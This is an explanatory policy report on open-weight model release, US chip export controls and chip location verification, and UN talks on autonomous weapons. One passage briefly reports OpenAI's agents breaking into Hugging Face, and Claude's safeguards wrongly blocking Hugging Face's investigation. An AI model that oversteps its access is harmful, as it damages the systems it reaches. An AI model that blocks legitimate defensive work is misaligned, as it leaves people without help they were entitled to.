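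A stricter rule would ban publishing the weights of any model above a set level of ability. In 2024, Chaudhry and Klein proposed withholding the weights of dangerous models. The companies' own danger levels could serve as the limit. Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached CB-1, the lower of its two levels. Open models lag by a few months, so a limit at CB-1 could soon bar the best of them, if it would not already. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a set of American policy options, expresses hope that safeguards will become robust enough to make its restrictions unnecessary.

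Liability would let victims sue a developer that published a dangerous model. It would give developers a financial reason to test their models without a regulator having to choose a limit. But a court would have to decide how to divide blame between the developer and whoever removed the safeguards. The damage from a pandemic would exceed what any company could pay, and an American judgment might be impossible to enforce against a developer in China.

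### The case for publishing weights

Everyone who relied on Fable 5 lost access to it for 18 days in June because one government objected. A laboratory running an open model on its own computers would have kept working. It could also have studied viruses without Anthropic's permission and without leaving confidential research on another company's servers. Nobody can take back published weights, so they are a practical protection against a few companies and one government controlling who may use the strongest models.

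Published weights also help safety research, because Guerra's team and O'Brien and colleagues could alter their models freely, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model. Defenders against cyberattacks sometimes need open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the safeguards on Claude models wrongly flagged Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open models instead.

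Open models also cost less. Any cloud company can host one, and the Manhattan Institute explains that competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions threaten innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security.

Many companies made a similar case in a July letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that it had 235 signatories by early August. The letter says closed models can also "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". It admits that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

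Anthropic did not sign. In a post for Anthropic, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied that the company had ever sought a ban. He disputed that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while defences take years (news.baeke.info, 2026). Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from limits on cheaper rivals, but the counterexample is sound, because vaccinating a population takes much longer than repairing a software flaw, which a company can do in days.

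Most of the benefits of open weights do not depend on detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens. A bank, a school or a programmer would lose almost nothing if a developer filtered that knowledge out. Virologists would lose more, but they could get it through vetted access to a closed model.

### Whether only the added risk should count

Supporters of open weights often argue that a new model should be judged by how much it adds to what people can already get, and OpenAI's test of gpt-oss followed this reasoning. The argument is right about a single release, because holding back a model that is no better than the ones people have already downloaded would protect nobody.

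Judging an open model by how much risk it adds works less well over a series of releases. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by a tenth over the one before. Every developer could truthfully say that its model had added little, but after eight releases the chance would have more than doubled.

An open model also has to be compared with models that people can use in the same way. A closed model that blocks questions about pathogens does not give the public its full abilities. An open model of equal ability could therefore add a great deal of risk without advancing the frontier.

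The FRONTIER Act avoids the first problem by not counting other general-purpose AI models as an existing source of information. Applied to open weights, that rule would stop the baseline from rising with each release. It could also keep a developer from publishing a model that adds nothing to those already in circulation. Regulators could compare a model with non-AI sources to decide whether it is dangerous, and with existing open models to decide whether a ban would achieve anything.

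### American, European and Chinese policy

The United States does not appear to have a federal rule against publishing the weights of a capable model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had considered action, including sanctions on Chinese companies that it suspects of copying American models. In August, Just Security described the US government as still considering restrictions. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work after publication only at the right chokepoints.

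The EU's AI Act allows developers to publish weights. It exempts freely licensed models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, in which case the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which seeks a middle way between open and closed release, considers existing rules ill-equipped for models that nobody can withdraw once they are published.

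China has moved furthest towards restricting open-weight models, though more because of cyberattacks and strategic control than biology. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping praised openness in a July speech but also demanded "security and controllability". On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must already register such exports, even though the list is still a draft.

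According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the draft's criteria for large models include training with 10²⁶ operations, having two trillion parameters or ranking among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Foreigners could still use the models through online services. The public consultation ran until 15 November.

The registration rule has not stopped open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). But Alibaba launched its latest flagship model without publishing the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models. A licence requirement could make open models lag further behind closed ones than any American rule would.

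Limits based on training compute may miss many models with published weights. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, one of the leading open models of early 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for systemic risk and about a seventeenth of the threshold in both the FRONTIER Act and the Chinese draft. Newer models may have used more, but training is also becoming more efficient. China's leaderboard criterion would cover a capable model trained with little compute. However, it measures rank instead of danger, so it could restrict a harmless model in the top ten and miss one in eleventh place that can explain how to make a pathogen more contagious.

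## Controls on AI chips and computing power

AI chips are physical goods, so a government can count and license them. It cannot do this with copies of a model's published weights, which can reach another country in minutes. A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, usually in one building or a few linked ones. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design many of the most powerful chips, and very few factories can make them. Those factories depend on machines from a handful of suppliers, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

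The United States uses this advantage mainly against China. In early December 2026, congressional negotiators agreed to attach three bills on chips to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets military policy and spending limits. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to consent to the bills, had done so the day before.

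The package had not passed by then, and its final text was not yet public. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures will probably become law. But the White House can still ask for changes at this stage. In 2025 it helped Nvidia get rid of a similar measure, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips.

### What the three bills would do

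| Bill | Target | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales of AI chips to China and other "countries of concern" | Bans sales of the strongest chips for at least 18 months, and gives Congress more oversight of export licences |
| Chip Security Act | Chips that someone diverts after a legal sale abroad | Requires a way to track a chip's location or check the owner's inventory |
| MATCH Act | Machines that make chips | Gives allies a deadline to match American controls, then applies those controls to their companies |

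Members of both parties sponsor the bills. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House added wording on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act and commented on the MATCH Act, but President Trump had not endorsed any of the three bills by mid-November. His adviser David Sacks opposed an earlier version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in January, when a House committee approved it 42 to 2. The Chinese government accuses the sponsors of using trade as a weapon.

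Nvidia and AMD asked the administration in September to get the provisions removed or changed, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Their position weakened in November after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that allegedly helped supply restricted chips to China.

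The MATCH Act would apply controls earlier in chip production than the other proposals. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), as introduced, gives officials 150 days from enactment to certify that allied countries have adopted equivalent controls. If allies have not, the United States would act alone, using a rule that extends its export law to foreign goods made with American technology. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the bill would also cut off all factories run by five Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and SMIC.

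Chipmaking machines need constant servicing by the engineers who build them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argued that ending this service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Negotiators have since softened the bill so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines. The effect on Chinese factories would depend on how often officials grant it.

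### Which chips China could still buy

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsors the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House. His June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), shows how the act could work, though the agreed text may differ. This version sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles.

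A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more would need a licence for sale to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Officials would have to refuse a licence if the TPP were 21,000 or more. Nvidia's H200, which scores about 16,000, falls between the two limits, and its newer Blackwell chips exceed both. Companies have designed chips to fit such limits before. Nvidia, for example, made the H20 for China to comply with earlier controls (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). Mast's version would make this harder by banning sales of any chip that scores at least 4,800 and first went on the market after 1 January 2026.

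For chips between the limits, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it, name the buyer and the quantity, and certify that the buyer does not support its country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations. Congress could stop the sale by joint resolution, but the president could veto the resolution. Mast compares the process to the one for foreign arms sales. In Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), he says the chips are about "the future of military warfare", not about children playing on their televisions.

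His June version would also cancel every existing licence for these sales. The Trump administration had agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy H200 chips. In November, Mast's committee disclosed that between December and May companies had asked to send 3.4 million advanced chips to China and that Commerce had approved 879,868. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon considers linked to the Chinese military.

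These figures count permissions and may be a poor guide to what China received. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped as of May. Mathur notes in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) that the disclosed records mark the orders as "not shipped". Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China, which leaves open whether it shipped some after May. No public record appears to settle this.

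### Chips rented through data centres abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could often rent them. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned exporting advanced chips to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it did not say whether this covered chips that stayed in a country such as Malaysia while a Chinese customer used them over the internet. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and that data centres there sold computing time to China.

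On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule, scheduled to take effect three days later, that requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to some foreign data centres. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or one of about twenty other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts 12 million TPP at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, if the supplier reports the arrangement.

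Suppose a Malaysian company has 2,000 H200 chips and a Chinese AI developer wants to rent 1,000 of them. At 16,000 TPP each, the rented chips total 16 million TPP, so the deal needs a licence. The Malaysian company is responsible even if someone else imported the chips, because Commerce treats the new use as a transfer. The deal would still need a licence if the developer rented through a Singapore subsidiary, because the rule is based on the ultimate parent. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a middleman who trains models for a restricted company.

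The developer could instead rent 500 chips from each of two unconnected companies. The rule adds up computing power across data centres only if they are linked and share work, so neither deal appears to need a licence. Two separate clusters would be poor for training one large model but adequate for running finished models or small experiments.

Suppliers must do much of the enforcement. They must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and if the data centre will not identify them, Commerce will presume that the supplier knows of a violation. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier files monthly reports. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to The National Law Review's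 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Officials will decide applications case by case, so they could refuse nearly all of them or approve most.

It may also face a challenge in court. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that cloud companies had relied for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give Commerce clear authority over remote access, but the Senate has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce itself had pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. The department now says its 2023 rule already banned much of this business, which will surprise companies that thought they were obeying the law. The remote-access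 provisions in the AI OVERWATCH Act could remove some of the doubt if they remain in the final text.

### Checking where a chip is

A licence controls the first sale of chips, but the buyer can then resell or move them. The Chip Security Act is meant to detect this. As introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, it would have required, within 180 days of enactment, location verification for every advanced chip sold abroad. Representative Bill Huizenga, its Republican sponsor, later proposed a looser version. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gave the Commerce Department up to a year to write a final rule and let it choose among several methods, including on-site audits and regular statements by an American company that it still controls its chips.

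The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) calls the technical method "ping-based location verification". A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. In a secure version, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signed number back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 kilometres of distance:

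maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip would be within 1,500. Mainland China is roughly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not there. A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is but never nearer, and checks from several servers narrow down its location.

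This proves that a device holding the chip's key answered from inside a circle at a particular moment. It does not identify the user, so a banned customer can still be using a chip in an approved building. A skilled smuggler who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place. A chip that fails to answer may be in China, but it may also be broken or unplugged, so Huizenga's version gives companies time to check before they report a failure.

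It also says that Commerce may not be directed to require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a set area. A smuggled chip would keep working, and the alarm would only give investigators a lead. This weakens enforcement, but a remote switch in every chip would be a target for hackers and would make foreign customers wary of buying American chips.

Nvidia and other companies had said through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show where processors are for American government audits. The announcement makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible, but it does not show that the software would defeat a determined smuggler. Huizenga's version orders a study of how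 much it would cost to tamper with or disable such mechanisms.

### Cloud customers and large training runs

A company that rents out chips knows more than a location check can reveal. It knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and can estimate the size of a training run from that:

training compute = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds

An H100 or H200 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a common setting, and a well-run training job might get 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips running for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

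In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including those who came through foreign resellers, and to report when a foreigner trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department published a proposal in January 2024 but does not appear to have completed it. The rules would resemble banks' duty to know their customers and report suspicious transfers.

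Reporting by cloud companies has some of the same weaknesses. A customer can avoid it by using a front company or splitting the work among several providers. Cloud companies usually promise not to look at customers' data, so they can see that a training run is large without knowing whether the model will write advertisements or design proteins. The largest developers also own data centres, and using these involves no rental that would trigger a report, so the 2023 order required developers to report too.

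The November rule keeps the customer check but uses it for a different purpose. Suppliers must find out who owns a data centre's customers, but nobody has to report a training run. The rule would not stop an extremist group in Europe from renting 2,000 chips if the group had no link to a restricted country. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes how that bill would let Commerce regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology more generally. The bill would not itself require anyone to report dangerous training, though Commerce could perhaps use it to create such a requirement.

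### Thresholds in FLOP and how they age

Most rules on large training runs define "large" by training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The 2023 order required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected its weights and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them, starting at 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips.

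Even the lower threshold was high for many biological design tools. Training RFdiffusion, a protein design tool, took 500 times less computing power than that. AlphaFold 3, trained with about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, would have been just above the threshold if officials had counted its training data as biological sequences.

President Trump has revoked the order, but the number 10²⁶ still appears in other places, such as the FRONTIER Act. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a Biden-era rule that also used the number to define the closed models whose weights Commerce planned to control as exports. Commerce never enforced that rule and withdrew it in November. Some proposals would put limits on training into a treaty.

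Training compute thresholds are useful mainly because developers can work out a model's training compute before training starts, whereas they can test for dangerous abilities only once the model exists. But developers keep learning to get the same ability from less computing, through better algorithms and data. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, an ability that first took *C* operations will take *C* / *r*ᵗ after *t* years. Nobody knows *r* exactly, and it may differ between abilities, so the table uses two values.

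| Years later | If needs fall threefold a year | If needs fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

After three years, a developer could reproduce the ability that justified the threshold with a run using only 1/27 to 1/216 of the threshold's computing power. Lowering the threshold at the same rate would keep such runs covered, but it would soon also cover harmless projects at universities and small companies. If the threshold stayed fixed, the largest developers would report every new model while a smaller developer could repeat their work of three years earlier unobserved. A threshold is therefore most useful for spotting the first model with a new ability. Once evaluators have found a dangerous ability, a regulator needs a way to test smaller models for it too.

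### Slowing a state and stopping a small group

The November rule's trigger of about 750 chips gives an idea of what controls on computing power can prevent. The following times are rough estimates that assume, as before, that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the general threshold | 10²⁶ | More than 10 years |
| The same ability three years later, threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 5 months |
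| The same ability three years later, sixfold | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 18 days |
| A model at the biological threshold | 10²³ | About 4 days |
| RFdiffusion | 2 × 10²⁰ | About 11 minutes |

Chip controls can slow a country's development and use of AI. A country short of chips will have trouble training a frontier model at the same time as its rivals, and will have less capacity to run models, which matters to an army or security service that wants to process millions of messages or images a day. The controls also make the largest training runs hard to hide, since somebody has to buy or rent the chips.

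Chip controls can do very little about a small group that wants a biological weapon. A single H100 could train a tool the size of RFdiffusion in about six days, and the group would not need to train one because RFdiffusion is free to download. Running a published language model takes one or a few servers. Mast's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act also leaves out chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, which can run many smaller models.

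The American chip rules, like the June order against Anthropic's models, restrict access by nationality, so a government on good terms with Washington can buy chips to monitor its own population.

### Smuggling, lost sales and Chinese substitutes

Critics' first objection is that restricted chips reach China anyway. The Megaspeed affair gives this claim some support. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six other companies from the region to its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell them, until 23 November 2026. Better tracking would not have helped much if officials were slow to act on what they already suspected.

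Smugglers still have to pay middlemen, lose some shipments and go without the maker's support, and moving 100,000 chips is far harder to conceal than moving a few hundred. Chip controls can therefore keep a rival from building the largest clusters even if some chips get through, and most of their value comes from preventing clusters of that size.

Lost sales are a more direct objection. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so the MATCH Act, an American bill, could cost the Dutch company proportionally more than Nvidia. The bill's sponsors reply that American toolmakers already lose business to foreign competitors who face weaker rules. For chips, the loss also depends on whether other customers would buy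 the ones that China cannot. When supply is short, a chip refused to Tencent may go to an American company instead, and Huang himself told senators in December that the best chips should go to American firms.

The chip companies' strongest argument is that controls create Chinese competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the restrictions a "failure" that helped Huawei become Nvidia's main Chinese rival. If Chinese developers have to use Chinese chips, Huawei gets the revenue and experience to improve them, and the United States loses whatever influence it had as a supplier.

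But China's government was already pursuing self-reliance in chips, and it limits foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies catch up. The disagreement is about whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips freely. Mast's June version would require the administration to answer this question in a strategy for Congress and to estimate what Chinese AI companies could do with domestic chips alone.

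Public evidence is thin, but requests to send 3.4 million chips to China in about six months suggest that Chinese companies could not get enough good ones at home, although asking for a licence commits nobody to a purchase. If that shortage lasts, American sales would add to China's total computing power, and controls on those sales would limit it. This effect would shrink as Chinese factories expanded, which is why supporters want the same package to include the MATCH Act, which would limit sales of chipmaking machines. Without such limits, a ban on chip sales mainly gives Huawei's suppliers time to catch up.

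## The proposed international rules on autonomous weapons

Chip controls may slow a rival's military AI, but they do not limit how an army uses the weapons it already has. Governments met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty that would set such limits for autonomous weapon systems. They gave themselves two years to develop an international instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding.

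### A convention that needs everyone's consent

The meeting was the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention, adopted in 1980, is meant to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Its rules are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. States choose which protocols to accept, so a new one on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that accepted it.

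The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, even for a protocol it would never join. At the previous review conference, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing treaty talks that a majority wanted, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). *Lowest Common Denominator* (Geith, 2026) finds that several great powers consistently oppose new rules and that weaker states respond by forming coalitions. Together, this opposition and the coalitions make it harder for states to trade concessions, which consensus normally encourages.

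Members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to agree on the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which let opponents of a treaty take part without committing themselves to one. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. It finished its report on the night of 4 September 2026.

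### The November compromise

Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Support had grown quickly since September 2025, when 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. A year later, 76 states supported negotiations. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

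The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters' reporting. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the *Guardian*'s coverage, reports that Russia also dragged out the talks. They ended in the early hours of 21 November.

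The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so members settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The experts' group will write the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The change of verb matters because not every state wants a treaty, and a state can accept strict wording in 2027 and then insist in 2028 that it is voluntary.

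The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. According to Anews, she also told reporters that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how members carry out existing rules.

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so opponents cannot block a resolution there. In October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, with the support of 163 states. An earlier resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). In December 2025 the United States joined Russia and three other states in voting against a broader resolution on military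 AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. These resolutions are not binding, so governments give up little by voting for them.

### What the experts agreed in September

The experts' report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons, working together with other components, that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on the last day of the session that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. The definition excludes an attack on a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. But it applies if they specify only a class of targets and the system decides which ones to hit.

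The rest of the report sets out what states should do about such weapons. The table lists the main elements, along with the changes made in the final week and the gaps delegations pointed out afterwards.

| Subject | What the elements contain | What states removed or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | No use of systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war | A separate ban on targeting people |
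| Human judgement and control | Required for compliance with that law, and exercised directly or indirectly | Some practical guidance on how to apply it |
| Testing and risk | Measures throughout a weapon's life, so that people can understand its use and likely effects | References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability |
| Legal reviews | Each state checks a weapon against its own legal obligations | When to review a weapon again after modifying it |
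| Accountability | Measures to keep people and states responsible | How to put them into practice |
| Scope | International humanitarian law | Other international law, ethics, and references to design and development |

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames the deletions on certain states, including Russia and the United States. The United States wanted flexibility, particularly on human judgement, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental last-minute changes to a text three years in the making.

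Losing the four words on testing may do the most damage. Engineers can measure whether a weapon is "reliable", and a regulator can ask for the results, but a duty to understand a weapon's likely effects leaves each army to decide how much understanding is enough.

Turkey also stated for the record that "must" in the text refers only to a state's existing duties, and that human control does not mean constant direct control. If other members read the text the same way, even a binding version would add little to existing law.

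### Two tiers, and the Red Cross version

Most proposals take a two-tier approach, banning some autonomous weapons outright and regulating the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long an army can use them. Guterres supports this approach, and France said in September that the experts' elements confirm it. The dispute is mainly about which weapons to ban.

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, supported the July draft as a basis for negotiation. It backed the draft's ban on using systems whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, but it also wanted two additions that are not existing rules of war.

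The first rule would ban any system triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. This wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty. The ICRC argues that using such a weapon in almost any realistic combat situation would carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that such weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

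The second would let the remaining systems attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. A bus carrying soldiers can also be a lawful target, but it becomes a civilian bus again when the soldiers get off. A system with the bus on its target list may not detect the change.

### Three invented weapons

The following weapons are hypothetical. The results come from one reading of the July draft and of In den Bosch's account of the definition, and lawyers could dispute them.

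| Weapon | Covered by the definition? | Under the July draft | With the Red Cross additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Yes | Legal with human control | Legal with human control |
| A drone that finds armoured vehicles in a marked area | Yes | Depends on where and how the army uses it | The same, and only against military vehicles |
| A drone that attacks people matching a profile | Yes | Not banned as such | Banned |

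The definition is wide enough to cover the gun, even though the gun is defensive. Its crew turns on the automatic mode because a person would react too slowly, and the gun then fires at anything that approaches with the speed and path of a missile. It would satisfy the rules fairly easily, since it protects a small area for a short time and the crew can switch it off. The crew would still have to keep friendly aircraft away and avoid using the automatic mode near an airport.

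The armoured-vehicle drone is the difficult case. A commander marks a square ten kilometres on each side, and for two hours the drone searches it and attacks any armoured vehicle it finds. The definition would probably not apply if scouts had already identified one column and the drone could attack only those vehicles, but here the drone chooses which vehicles to attack.

The commander can anticipate the drone's effects quite well in an empty desert, but in a town it may encounter an armoured ambulance, which the law protects, or a bank's armoured van. The army could reduce the risk with a smaller area, a shorter search or a live link that lets an operator call the drone back. It would also have to test the drone on vehicles that are burnt, muddy or half hidden. Whether using the drone is lawful therefore depends as much on the mission as on the drone itself, so inspecting it in a factory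 would not be enough to decide.

The last drone attacks adults carrying rifles. Under the July draft, a government could argue that this is legal in a trench system from which all civilians have fled. The drone would still have to recognise a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. Among civilians, even a small error rate would be serious. Suppose 100 fighters are in a town with 5,000 civilians, and the drone selects 95 of the fighters but also 1% of the civilians. It would attack 50 civilians, about a third of everyone it selected.

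Under the ICRC's ban, states would not have to agree on which places are empty enough. If the treaty covered policing as well as war, the ban would also stop a government from using a profile of age, sex or clothing against protesters. The September report refers only to the law of war, so it would not protect them.

### What the main governments want

The United States says it wants to keep working within the convention. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate praised the agreed definition and asked for several years of work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States would also voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law. The United States prefers national guidelines to a treaty, and in 2021 it proposed a code of conduct.

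The United States' own guideline is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before soldiers receive them. Human-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden attacks, such as missile-defence guns, are exempt from this review.

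The directive requires the armed forces to test these weapons in realistic conditions, which is more than many countries have done. But it bans no category of weapon, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. The department can also rewrite the directive without consulting Congress or an ally, much as Anthropic reworded its own danger levels.

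Russia rejects any additional restrictions. Its delegate said that existing law fully covers these weapons, that each state should decide how to exercise human control, and that the weapons can reduce the harm of war. Russia wants the experts' group to remain a forum for discussion and calls talks elsewhere counterproductive.

China's position is less clear. It supports developing rules within the convention, under a mandate that everyone accepts. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it among 40 countries calling for new law, but China wanted that law to cover only the use of the weapons, which would let it continue to build them. A Chinese working paper of 2022 described the systems it considered unacceptable so narrowly that an army would have little reason to want one. One of its criteria was that nobody could stop the system once it had started.

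India wants more time for discussion and warns against stigmatising new technology or hindering legitimate research. It proposes that states compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. Like Russia, it opposes parallel talks in other forums.

The states that want a treaty differ on how far to compromise. Austria said another mandate merely to discuss the subject would settle nothing. Panama suggested cutting the meetings to five days a year if they were only going to repeat old debates. Switzerland could accept a mix of binding and voluntary rules. France was willing to negotiate a treaty but would accept a mandate that everyone could support.

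Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict all others. It called the November mandate "watered-down".

### Whether existing law is enough

International humanitarian law already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. These duties apply to every weapon, so Russia is right that existing law covers autonomous weapons. For example, an army already breaks the law if it sends a drone into a crowded market without knowing what it will hit.

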